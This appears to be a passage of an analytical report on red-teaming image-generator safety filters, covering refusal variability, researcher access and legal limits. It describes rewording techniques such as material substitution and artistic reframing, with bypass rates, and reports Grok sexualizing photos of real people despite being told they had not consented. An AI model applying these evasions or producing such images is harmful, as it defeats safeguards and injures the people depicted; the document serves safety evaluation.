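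How often a hosted service returns a safe picture instead of blocking a prompt depends on the subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, with the main version of the model, 89.1% of sexual prompts led to a block and 10.4% to a safe picture. For hateful content, 11.9% led to a block and 87.7% to a safe picture. An outsider testing for hateful content would therefore see mostly harmless pictures and few refusals, and could easily conclude that the filter was doing very little.

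### Different answers to the same prompt

A tester can repeat a Stable Diffusion run exactly by fixing the seed, but Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt on one attempt and accepted it on another. They think the variation comes from a language model that can rewrite the prompt differently each time. DALL·E 2 had no rewriting step, and when Yang and colleagues reused the SneakyPrompt prompts that had passed its filter, all of them passed again.

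A single refusal from a service like DALL·E 3 is weak evidence that a prompt doesn't work. If a dog prompt gets through 20% of the time, a tester needs 14 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96). For 42 such prompts, that is 588 requests. A tester who tried each prompt only once would see about 8 succeed and might wrongly dismiss the other 34.

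### What disagreement between two services proves

Villa and colleagues collected 42 base prompts from earlier studies, translated them into a total of 27 languages including English, and combined each version with three prefixes (instructions placed before the prompt). This gave 42 × 27 × 3 = 3,402 prompts. They sent 84 of them to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3:

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 refused |
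|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 refused | 11 | 18 |

DALL·E 2 accepted 58 of the 84 prompts and DALL·E 3 accepted 55, a difference too small to show that either service is stricter. But they disagreed on 19 prompts (23%), with each service accepting some that the other refused.

Villa and colleagues wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried DALL·E 2's filters over into DALL·E 3. If it had, DALL·E 3 should have refused every prompt that DALL·E 2 refused, but it accepted eight of them. The 11 prompts that only DALL·E 2 accepted are consistent with the filters having been carried over, because OpenAI could have kept the old filters and added a stricter one.

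The eight prompts aren't conclusive either, because DALL·E 3 might run the old filters after rewriting the prompt. To check this, Villa and colleagues took 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and sent them to DALL·E 2, which refused 23. They conclude that DALL·E 3's filters don't include all of DALL·E 2's.

This is probably right about the prompt filters, but some of the 23 refusals might instead have come from DALL·E 2's check of the finished picture. Both services could use the same image check and still give different results, because their models produce different pictures from the same text. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know which check caused each refusal.

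Random variation could also explain the disagreement between the two services. If 38 of the 84 prompts were borderline and passed half the time, two copies of the same service would disagree on about 19 of them, as many as in this test. DALL·E 2's consistency in Yang and colleagues' re-use test makes this less likely, but that test included only prompts that had already passed. Sending each of the 84 prompts to both services several times would have shown whether the disagreement was random.

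Villa and colleagues used the same reasoning to test whether the Moderation API was one of the filters. DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 of the 3,402 prompts (51%). It refused 344 of the 363 prompts that the Moderation API flagged (95%) and 1,308 of the other 3,039 (43%). Because 19 flagged prompts got through, Villa and colleagues conclude that DALL·E 3 doesn't use the Moderation API to refuse prompts. However, OpenAI could have used the same underlying classifier with a more lenient cut-off, which would also let some flagged prompts through. Their similar conclusion about DALL·E 2 depends on a single prompt.

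Villa and colleagues also inferred the order of the filters from response times and designed attacks that got past some of them.

### Filters that change

A hosted filter may have changed before anyone can repeat a test, whereas a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion's filter makes the same decisions now as it did in 2022. Villa and colleagues presented their results in August 2025, five months after OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described an image generator newer and more capable than DALL·E 3.

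OpenAI has continued to change its filters. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, from April 2026, describes safety classifiers that check the request before it reaches the image model. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5* card, from September, a language model does this instead, and the service now also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

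A provider can also change its rules without releasing a new model. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* includes a statement, apparently by OpenAI, that the company would adjust its policies as it learned more about how people used the model. If a prompt passes on Monday and fails on Friday, a tester can't easily tell whether the rules changed or the result varied at random. Testers can partly address this by sending the same control prompts at the start and end of a study. A large shift in the results would suggest that the service changed during the study.

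Even the developer's own figures are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's April card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that, in standard mode, 0.9% of test images were prohibited and would have reached the user. When OpenAI used the same model as a baseline in September, the figure was 1.64%. The company may have used different prompts, settings or criteria, so the increase doesn't mean the filter got worse. The September card gives 1.09% and 1.41% for the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5, and OpenAI reports that neither is a statistically significant improvement on 1.64%.

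### Testers whom the developer invites

Developers can give selected testers access that the public lacks. For GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, invited testers worked with versions whose training and safeguards were at different stages of completion, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*. Ten people tested early versions in the first phase, and 30 took part in the second. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and the ordinary iPhone app only in the last.

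That work focused largely on speech, but the same access would solve several problems in testing image filters. An outsider who asks for a dog and gets a picture of an empty park can't tell whether the model failed to draw the dog or the filter stopped it. A tester with access could find out by sending the same prompt with and without the safeguards.

For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) used vetted testers from its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts, and from the company Scale AI. They started after OpenAI's internal testing, worked on topics that the company had prioritized, and could develop their own ways of getting round the safeguards. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test with two measures:

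- "not_unsafe", which tracks whether the system produces content that breaks OpenAI's rules
- "not_overrefuse", which tracks whether it refuses requests that it should accept

The second measure is needed because a service that refused every request would do perfectly on the first.

Developers can turn testers' conversations into an automated test that checks each new version for problems people have already found. The test can't replace the testers, because a recorded conversation doesn't adapt to a refusal as a person does. If the new version answers the first message differently, the recorded second message may no longer make sense. A new version can therefore pass the test and still fail in new conversations.

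The cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 report only automated tests of how well the filters stop prohibited images. The 2.0 card also describes one human review, in which OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found a few accurate enough to help, and OpenAI added a filter rule for such material. Neither card reports how often people got past the filters when they could revise their prompts freely, which would be the closest comparison to the manual tests of Stable Diffusion.

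The developer also chooses which testers to invite and which topics to prioritize, and it publishes the results in its own report. Outsiders have much less access, but they can study problems the developer hasn't asked about and publish unwelcome results.

### Account limits and legal protection

Rate limits can slow down an outsider's study of a hosted service, even if the provider doesn't object to the testing. The provider can also suspend the tester's account, which can end the study. OpenAI says in its 2026 cards that it suspends some accounts when it detects ongoing patterns of misuse related to biological risks.

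Automated attack detection could make manual testing harder for legitimate testers. Villa and colleagues suggest that providers look for series of very similar requests, like SneakyPrompt's, in which some are refused and others succeed. But a careful manual test produces the same pattern, because the tester changes one detail at a time and repeats each version. A well-funded attacker can switch to another account, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge, while a researcher who follows the rules may have to stop.

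They also recommend hiding rewritten prompts from users and temporarily storing refused prompts so that the service can refuse them again immediately. Both measures would hinder attackers, but they would also prevent testers from seeing what the model was asked to draw and from measuring how consistently the service answers. Villa and colleagues criticize OpenAI's filters for a lack of transparency, which these measures would worsen.

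Legal protection could reduce the risk to researchers without making more information public. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that companies' terms of service and enforcement discourage independent safety research. They propose a "safe harbor", in which companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. They think the companies' own research programmes are an inadequate substitute because they lack independence and include too narrow a range of people.

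It is hard for a provider to tell who is acting in good faith, because a researcher's request for a forbidden picture can look exactly like anyone else's. The provider needs other evidence, such as registration in advance or a commitment to report the results privately first. If the provider alone decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics, but if anyone can claim protection after being caught, suspensions become much less useful. An independent body that approves researchers would address both problems, but it would need funding, and providers would have to accept its decisions.

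Outside researchers have had mixed responses when they reported problems. Yang and colleagues contacted OpenAI through its online portal and by email and received no answer, while Stability AI discussed the findings with them and wanted to develop stronger filters together. Villa and colleagues reported a flaw in ChatGPT's interface to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and the company acknowledged it three days later. The interface had exposed information by mistake, which is closer to an ordinary security bug than to a prompt that gets past a filter, so the report may have been easier for OpenAI to handle.

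Villa and colleagues stayed within the service's rate limits, were the only people to view the potentially harmful material, and shared their paper with OpenAI before publication. A safe harbor could require precautions like these in exchange for protection. OpenAI's 2026 cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention account suspensions but no exemption for outside researchers. The omission is only weak evidence that no exemption exists, since a company would be more likely to put one in its terms of service or its policy on reporting flaws.

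## Plain-language rewording on open and hosted systems

In 2023, none of the hand-written prompts that Yang and colleagues tried on DALL·E 2 bypassed its safety filter. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 49% to 74% for hand-written prompts on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. These prompts are ordinary sentences that people can write without a search program or any access to the model. The team also tested this approach on Stable Diffusion, where they could choose the image filter.

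### Five kinds of rewording

Mustafa and colleagues tested five ways of rewording a request that a filter would normally refuse.

Artistic reframing presents the subject as part of an artwork or a historical image. A filter that blocked all nudity in art would block many works in museums, so developers have a reason to make filters more lenient with such requests.

Material substitution describes the subject as an object made of some material instead of a living thing, so the prompt contains few of the words on a typical blocklist. It also changes the picture's colour and texture but not its shape, which may confuse an image classifier trained mostly on photographs.

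Pseudo-educational framing makes a prompt look like a request for a medical or scientific illustration. Real teaching material uses the same anatomical words, so a word list that blocks one also blocks the other.

Lifestyle and subculture styling adds details of fashion, setting and mood around the subject. It resembles prompt dilution, which makes a picture less similar to any one blocked concept.

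Ambiguous action puts a threatening detail into a harmless story. Each word and object may be acceptable by itself, with the threat coming only from how they fit together, so a filter that checks for particular words or objects won't detect it.

Mustafa and colleagues also suggest which stage of a typical moderation system each kind defeats. This is a hypothesis, because companies don't publish their systems and the researchers recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. Their formal list of categories includes disguised spelling, which they didn't test, and leaves out material substitution, which had the highest success rates.

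### Results on Stable Diffusion

For Stable Diffusion, the team took prompts from I2P, Schramowski's collection of user prompts, and rewrote them in natural language. They checked the images with Stable Diffusion's own filter, the Q16 classifier, and MHSC, a classifier that Qu and colleagues trained for *Unsafe Diffusion*.

They measured the attack success rate (ASR), counting a picture as a success if it passes the filters and shows unsafe content. ASR-1 is the share of prompts that succeed with one picture per prompt, and ASR-4 is the share with at least one success in four pictures.

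| Kind of rewording | Own filter, ASR-1 | Own filter, ASR-4 | Q16, ASR-1 | MHSC, ASR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 59.15% | 73.55% | 54.95% | 43.71% |
| Artistic reframing | 34.76% | 63.41% | 33.89% | 20.82% |
| Ambiguous action | 32.35% | 62.71% | 31.15% | 18.27% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | 31.51% | 61.86% | 30.66% | 17.13% |
| Lifestyle styling | 17.89% | 57.58% | 17.61% | 13.71% |

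The best automated method in the comparison, from *PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had an ASR-1 of 69.53% against Stable Diffusion's own filter. *PLA* trained a program to write prompts by comparing the resulting pictures with a target picture. Material substitution did about as well as two other automated methods, which reached 58.26% and 61.30%. Four of the five kinds did better than SneakyPrompt, which reached 24.80%.

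Mustafa and colleagues appear to have copied the results for all six automated methods from Lyu and colleagues, whose table contains the same figures to two decimal places. This probably explains why Mustafa and colleagues give the model as Stable Diffusion 1.4 in their text but 1.5 in their table. Lyu and colleagues attacked version 1.5 and used version 1.4 only to make target pictures. If Mustafa and colleagues ran their own prompts on 1.4, as they write, their results and those for the automated methods come from different models.

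The prompts probably differed too. The copied figures come from 100 prompts about nudity, but Mustafa and colleagues describe a set that also covers violence. Stable Diffusion's filter has no concept for violence, so violent prompts would raise the success rate against it. The copied rows also omit the better of Lyu and colleagues' two versions, which had an ASR-1 of 71.44%.

SneakyPrompt's scores differ widely between experiments. Yang and colleagues measured a re-use rate of 69.35% on Stable Diffusion's filter. Lyu and colleagues measured an ASR-1 of 24.80% in tests where the prompts also had to pass a word list and the pictures had to be unsafe. A gap of ten or even twenty points between a hand-written and an automated method from different experiments is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

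It is also unclear who decided that a picture was unsafe. Mustafa and colleagues mention "qualitative inspection" but don't describe it. A checker's output can't show that a picture it passed was unsafe. If the labels did come from the checkers, the first column of the table would count pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter flagged as unsafe instead of pictures that bypassed it.

Lyu and colleagues' results for violence make that reading less likely. The version of their program in Mustafa and colleagues' table had an ASR-4 of 92.04% for violent prompts with Stable Diffusion's filter. A filter that looks only for sexual content should pass most violent pictures, so 92% is believable as a bypass rate but would be very strange as the share of violent pictures the filter flagged.

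### Why four tries add less than expected

Artistic reframing had an ASR-1 of 34.76%. If every prompt had that same chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in four would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.3476)^4 \approx 0.82$$

The reported ASR-4 is only 63.41%. The likely reason is that some prompts succeed often and others rarely or never, so the successes cluster.

Suppose a tester has 100 prompts for getting a dog past a filter, with an ASR-1 of 35%. If each prompt works 35% of the time, about 82 of them will work at least once in four tries. If 35 prompts always work and the other 65 never do, the extra tries add nothing and ASR-4 is also 35%. In general, if *p* is a prompt's chance of success and *E* denotes the average over all prompts,

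$$\text{ASR-}N = E\left[1 - (1-p)^N\right]$$

Differences between prompts can only lower this value for a given ASR-1. The same calculation for all five kinds gives:

| Kind of rewording | ASR-1 | ASR-4 if all prompts were equally good | Reported ASR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 59.15% | 97.2% | 73.55% |
| Artistic reframing | 34.76% | 81.9% | 63.41% |
| Ambiguous action | 32.35% | 79.1% | 62.71% |
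| Pseudo-educational framing | 31.51% | 78.0% | 61.86% |
| Lifestyle styling | 17.89% | 54.5% | 57.58% |

Both figures for artistic reframing would result if, for example, a third of the prompts never worked and the rest worked about 52% of the time. A filter that checks the prompt could cause this, because it blocks the same text whatever the seed. The figures for material substitution would result if about a quarter of the prompts never worked and the rest worked 80% of the time.

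Lifestyle styling is the exception, since its reported ASR-4 is three points above the maximum. With around 100 prompts, that difference could easily be chance. But a result this high would mean that these prompts hardly differed from each other, unlike the other four kinds. This could make sense for a form of dilution, where the result depends heavily on the seed.

ASR-4 can make kinds of rewording look more alike than they are. Material substitution succeeded more than three times as often as lifestyle styling with one picture per prompt, but only about 1.3 times as often with four. ASR-1 is better for estimating how many unwanted pictures a filter lets through, and ASR-4 for estimating how many prompts will work for someone who keeps trying.

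### Results on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen

On the other systems, Mustafa and colleagues made 150 attempts with each kind of rewording. They tested proprietary services through their public interfaces at default safety settings.

| System | Material substitution | Artistic reframing | Ambiguous action | Pseudo-educational framing | Lifestyle styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 71.33% | 62.00% | 59.33% | 50.00% | 50.67% |
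| Sora | 74.00% | 66.67% | 62.33% | 54.67% | 49.33% |
| Grok | 73.67% | 69.33% | 63.00% | 56.67% | 54.00% |
| Qwen | 69.33% | 59.67% | 58.67% | 52.00% | 51.33% |

With 150 independent attempts, each rate has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, so most of the differences between systems could be chance. The similarity is surprising, since four companies with their own models and rules had average rates between 58% and 63%, and the five kinds ranked in almost the same order on every system, including Stable Diffusion.

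The rates are also higher than the ASR-1 figures for Stable Diffusion's filter, even though a hosted service may check both the prompt and the picture. Lifestyle styling had an ASR-1 of 18% on Stable Diffusion but succeeded about half the time on the other systems. Mustafa and colleagues don't state whether an attempt meant one picture or several. The other systems' rates are much closer to Stable Diffusion's ASR-4 figures, so an attempt may have included several pictures.

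### Why the rates are so much higher than zero

The difference in prompts probably explains a good deal. The 2023 prompts still named the unwanted content, while the 2026 prompts avoid naming it.

The services differ as well. Newer image models are better at drawing long or unusual descriptions, so a reworded request is more likely to produce the intended picture. But nobody ran the 2023 prompts on the 2026 systems or the 2026 prompts on DALL·E 2, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the prompts and how much from the services.

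A service that refuses every prompt has a bypass rate of zero under any definition of success, so a looser definition can't explain the zero. It could explain why the newer rates are so high. Lyu and colleagues had six people judge the pictures that automated methods obtained from DALL·E 3, using 20 prompts about nudity and 20 about violence. The highest ASR-4 was 45.09% for nudity and 51.98% for violence, and SneakyPrompt reached only 6.57% and 13.11%. It would be surprising if simple rewording did much better than all these methods under the same standard.

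The doubt is greatest for material substitution. Whether a marble spaniel breaks a rule against pictures of dogs depends on what the rule is for, and the same is true of a nude statue and a rule against nudity. If the rules permit a picture, generating it isn't a failure of the filter. Grok's rules might permit a nude statue. According to The Hans India's *X Curbs Grok’s Bikini Edits on Real People*, Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that Grok's adult mode was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults.

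Similar problems affect the other kinds. A provider may deliberately allow anatomical posters or paintings with nude figures, and a menacing scene may be no more violent than a film poster. To establish whether a picture bypassed the filter, the judges would have to apply the provider's written rules to it and know how often the service refused the plain version of the request. Mustafa and colleagues write that filters typically block direct requests, but they give no rate.

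### Errors in the reported figures

All ten averages that Mustafa and colleagues give for their own prompts on Stable Diffusion are wrong. For lifestyle styling, the three ASR-4 values are 57.58%, 43.38% and 35.62%, which average 45.53%, but the table gives 35.54%. The averages for the copied methods are correct. Every error understates the success of the team's own prompts. The team may have updated the individual figures without recalculating the averages.

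Four of the 20 rates for the other systems are impossible with 150 attempts. For example, 62.33% of 150 is 93.5 attempts. All four work out to a whole number plus a half, which could happen if two people judged the pictures, disagreed about one and averaged their scores. The paper doesn't mention such a procedure.

The description of the systems has gaps too. Grok appears in the results but not in the list of models tested. The list includes "Qwen 2" but cites a report on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets images and doesn't generate them.

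These problems make the individual percentages unreliable. The broader finding that plain rewording sometimes works is easier to believe, because it holds whether the true rate is 30% or 70%, and reporters also found examples independently.

### Reporters' tests of Grok

In January 2026, users were making sexualized images of real people with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. On 14 January, Musk's social network X announced restrictions to stop this (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Several news organizations then tested whether the restrictions worked.

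The most detailed results are in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), which NDTV republished as *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to sexualize them. They told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Using their own photographs let them test requests for non-consensual images without making any of strangers.

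Grok produced sexualized images for Reuters reporters in 45 of 55 cases (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 cases (67%) on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the first 45, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable. Reuters could not tell whether the rate fell because the system had changed or by chance. With samples this small, two batches from an unchanged system would differ by that much about one time in ten.

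Reuters also encountered unclear refusals on hosted services. Of the 24 requests that didn't produce a sexualized image of the subject, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases, Grok returned nothing, a generic error or a picture of somebody else.

The Reuters reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. In Mustafa and colleagues' results, by contrast, Gemini and Grok had similar bypass rates. The tasks were different, since Reuters asked for edits to photographs of real people and did not hide the purpose. Gemini could refuse plain requests like these and still accept reworded requests for imaginary figures.

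The Reuters figures are therefore best read as a baseline for undisguised requests, not as a bypass rate for rewording.

xAI repeatedly answered Reuters with the sentence "Legacy Media Lies." Meta stated that its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate images, and OpenAI that it had safeguards and monitored use. Alphabet, which owns Google, didn't reply.

Some of the images may not have broken X's announced restrictions, which covered Grok's public posts on X and places where such images are illegal. The Guardian found a similar gap, according to Diciu, in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*. Its reporters obtained sexualized videos of real women from Grok's standalone app and could post them on X.

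The Verge tested rewording more directly and found that Grok now refused some obvious requests, but slightly different wordings still produced very similar images, The Hans India reports. The account gives examples but no counts, so it shows that the restriction could be bypassed but not how often. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Wired searched published images, so its finding doesn't provide a bypass rate either.

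### Tests of other rules

In October 2026, the Guardian asked chatbots to remove the hijab from a computer-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, according to Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds*. Gemini refused at first but complied after the reporters asked indirectly.

This looks like a clear case of rewording, but one attempt with each wording can't rule out chance. When Arab News ran a similar test, Gemini complied with the request.

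ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove the woman's dress, so they applied a rule about clothing. Grok's explanation was that removing a hijab was a fairly ordinary change to clothing or hair. The failure to block hijab removal therefore resembles the gaps in Stable Diffusion's list of concepts more than a successfully disguised request. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment to the Guardian, according to Dnes.bg's *AI отказва да сваля рокля, но маха хиджаб*.

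Before the US midterm elections, two other groups tested whether image generators would create fake election images. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated tests from the spring on six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, and found real safety improvements at only one company.

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about candidates in 80% of cases. OpenAI's own September tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 found far lower rates of 1.09% and 1.41%. Both results can be correct because OpenAI tested a much wider range of requests and counted images that broke its own rules. NewsGuard counted images that spread a false claim, which those rules may not always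 prohibit.

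## Why testing by hand does not scale

Reuters needed only 55 attempts to show that Grok's new restrictions often failed. Showing that a filter works takes far more attempts, because the tester has to rule out rare failures for each kind of content and each language. When the developer changes the model or the filter, the tester has to repeat the tests.

### The size of a thorough test

Suppose a developer wants to claim that fewer than 1% of attempts get past a filter. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to support this claim with 95% confidence. Those runs cover one kind of content in one language. Stable Diffusion's filter has 17 sensitive concepts, and Villa and colleagues used prompts in 27 languages, so testing every combination would take

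$$300 \times 17 \times 27 = 137{,}700$$

images. If a person spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes about 1,150 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work, for one version of one model. OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 appeared about five months apart, so a lone tester who started on the first version would still have been working on it when the second came out.

Computing time is a much smaller problem. One graphics card could make all 137,700 images in less than ten days at Stöckl's rate of six seconds per image.

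The calculation also gives a low estimate of the number of runs, because it assumes that the tester sees no failures. A single failure raises the requirement from 300 runs to about 475. The 95% confidence also applies to each of the 459 combinations separately. If every combination had a true bypass rate of 1%, about 23 would still show no failures in 300 runs. Being 95% confident about all 459 at once takes about 908 runs for each, or roughly 417,000 images in total.

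A tester could save time by spreading 300 runs at random over all the combinations. That would be enough to put an upper bound on the average bypass rate, but it could miss a serious gap. If the filter always failed for one concept in one language and never failed otherwise, the average bypass rate would be only 0.2%, and the tester would have about an even chance of never trying the combination that fails.

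Small manual tests can still find common failures. If a filter lets through a third of attempts, as Stable Diffusion's did with a few published prompts, ten runs will probably reveal the problem. However, manual testing is too slow to show that rare failures are absent.

### A public competition

One way to test more is to involve more people. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. The first round ran from July to October 2023.

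A participant typed a prompt into a website, which sent it to DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The site showed up to 12 images in random order without naming the models. If one of the images was harmful, the participant could submit it with answers to four questions:

- how the prompt had caused the failure
- what a plain description of the image would be
- what kind of harm it showed
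- which group of people it targeted, if any

Five trained raters from a pool of 14 then judged each submission. The participant earned a fifth of a point for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The organisers also rewarded variety, to encourage participants to look for new failures instead of repeating one that worked.

The 214 people who tried at least one prompt made more than 12,000 different attempts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. For half of the submissions, the participant reported no particular strategy or couldn't tell why the model had failed. A tester working from a list of known tricks could easily miss such cases.

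The work was unevenly spread. One of the 88 participants tried about 7,161 prompts and submitted 566 of the pairs, or 37%, while half submitted three pairs or fewer. Judging the whole set took more than 630 hours, because each pair had five raters, who each spent just over five minutes on it, including the detailed questions. Judging 137,700 images the same way would take one person nearly 30 years of full-time work.

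The competition also couldn't measure a bypass rate, because participants submitted only the images they considered harmful. It did provide a large set of human judgements for testing automatic checkers. Quaye and colleagues counted an image as harmful unless at least three of the five raters called it safe, and compared these verdicts with a group of proprietary checkers and with Stable Diffusion's own filter. The percentages below follow from their results:

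| | Proprietary checkers | Stable Diffusion's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images missed | 14% | 60% |
| Harmless images flagged | 13% | 4% |

The 14% average combines very different results for different kinds of harm. The proprietary checkers missed about 0.5% of the sexual images but 41% of the violent ones.

Stable Diffusion's filter was bound to miss many violent images because its list contains only sexual concepts. It also missed at least two-fifths of the sexually explicit images. At least three raters labelled 769 images as sexually explicit, but the filter flagged only about 450 images of any kind.

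The 60% figure probably overstates how often the filter fails in ordinary use. Some of the image generators in the competition already had safety filters, which would have removed many easily detected images before participants could choose them. The images left from those generators were the ones such filters tend to miss.

### Judges disagree

Adding more judges doesn't settle what counts as harmful. Participants in the competition labelled 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters applied that label to only three images. The two groups agreed much more about sexual content, which participants reported in 821 images and at least three raters saw in 769. Raters also judged nearly half of the submitted prompts unsafe, although participants were looking for prompts that seemed safe.

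Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds influence what they recognise as a stereotype. The raters' training could also have influenced their judgements, since it taught them to apply particular rules.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied this disagreement with a larger and more varied group. The study used 1,000 of the competition's pairs and 637 raters, divided almost equally among 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

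Agreement among these people was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. It would probably be higher for ordinary images, because the researchers chose pairs that had divided earlier raters. The people who labelled images for *Unsafe Diffusion*, which were not selected this way, reached 0.49, although the question and the statistic were different.

The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman rated personal harm higher than a man did was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. People within the same group must therefore have disagreed a great deal too.

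Even so, the choice of judges can change a test's result. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, the size the competition used. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged as biased between 24 and 28 images that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. That is about 6% of the 450 pairs in the bias category, several times the 1% the developer in the earlier example wanted to guarantee.

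Simple mistakes cause a similar problem. The competition's organisers mixed in images with known answers, and the raters judged 92% of them correctly. A rater who wrongly called 8% of harmless images unsafe would report about 24 false failures in 300 harmless images, so the test couldn't show a bypass rate below 1% however good the filter was.

A majority vote among five raters would reduce the error to about 0.5% if their mistakes were independent. Raters tend to struggle with the same borderline images, so the improvement would be smaller. Using five raters also takes five times as much work as using one. Rastogi and colleagues paid each person $22.50 for about 50 pairs, or 45 cents per pair. At that price, five judgements for each of 137,700 images would cost about $310,000.

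### Languages and cultures

A tester can write convincing prompts only in languages they know, and machine translation helps with the words more than with what they imply. A gesture or phrase that is harmless in one country can be obscene in another. A tester who doesn't know the obscene meaning won't think to try it, and a judge who doesn't know it may mark an image that includes the gesture or phrase as safe.

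The competition was open to anyone, but its participants weren't representative. Based on visitor statistics, the organisers estimate that about 58% were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America. People in Africa visited the information page, but none entered prompts. The organisers later started a campaign to recruit participants in sub-Saharan Africa.

Recruiting testers doesn't fully solve this problem, because somebody also has to check what they find. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have trained raters in every region and often can't know the context behind a submission. If a tester in Ghana reports an insulting image and five raters elsewhere see nothing wrong with it, the failure won't appear in the results.

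### The effect on testers

Testers and judges may have to look at hundreds of violent or sexual images. At 30 seconds each, one person would check 960 images in an eight-hour day. *Adversarial Nibbler* acknowledges that producing and checking harmful images puts significant mental pressure on people.

Even a good filter does not reduce this exposure when testers measure the share of harmful images it misses, because they have to check the blocked images as well. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 harmful images, a user would see one, but a tester would have to look at all 100.

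The competition's organisers blurred images until a rater chose to see them. They also gave participants advice on handling traumatic material. They decided it would be unethical to make participants judge one another's submissions, so they hired professionals with access to support. Rastogi and colleagues showed only the prompt at first, let people skip the image and encouraged them to take breaks.

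These precautions are sensible, but they make large tests harder. Breaks take time, and raters who can skip the worst images will leave gaps in the data where the filter's failures matter most. The professional raters the organisers used were also probably less diverse than the participants.

Testers can avoid exposure to harmful images by using harmless stand-ins, as Yang and colleagues did with a filter for dogs and cats. Such a test can show how seeds or added detail affect this kind of filter, but not whether the original thresholds work for the original concepts.

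### Images that testers may not make

Making a sexual image of a child is a crime in many countries, even if the image is computer-generated and meant for testing a filter. Outsiders therefore couldn't use ordinary testing to check whether Stable Diffusion's special care concepts, which make the filter stricter when a picture resembles a child, achieved their purpose. Rando and colleagues offered only a hypothesis about this part of the filter.

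Testing a filter on each part of a banned image separately doesn't show how often it blocks the combination. Suppose the law banned pictures of dogs in kitchens. A tester could check whether the filter recognises empty kitchens and dogs on lawns, but couldn't find out how often it blocks dogs in kitchens, because each test image would be illegal.

British law on child sexual abuse images covers realistic AI images as well as photographs. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the law in 1994 to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs however they were made. A separate law from 2009 covers some images that don't look like photographs. A lawyer quoted in the article says AI images increasingly fall between the two, so it may be unclear which offence applies.

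These laws also affected the companies that build image generators. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), developers could not carry out safety testing because they risked criminal liability. A developer could filter its training data, but could not lawfully test whether this worked by trying to generate child sexual abuse images.

The British government proposed a defence for authorised testers in November 2025. The proposal covered more than the special care concepts. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) lists extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent alongside child abuse material. The defence became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the Act.

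The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess an image generator made for producing child sexual abuse material, unless authorised. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for the Secretary of State to permit "relevant organisations" to possess such generators, for example to test what the models can do. Testers can rely on this power only once regulations authorise them and the relevant part of the Act is in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June 2026.

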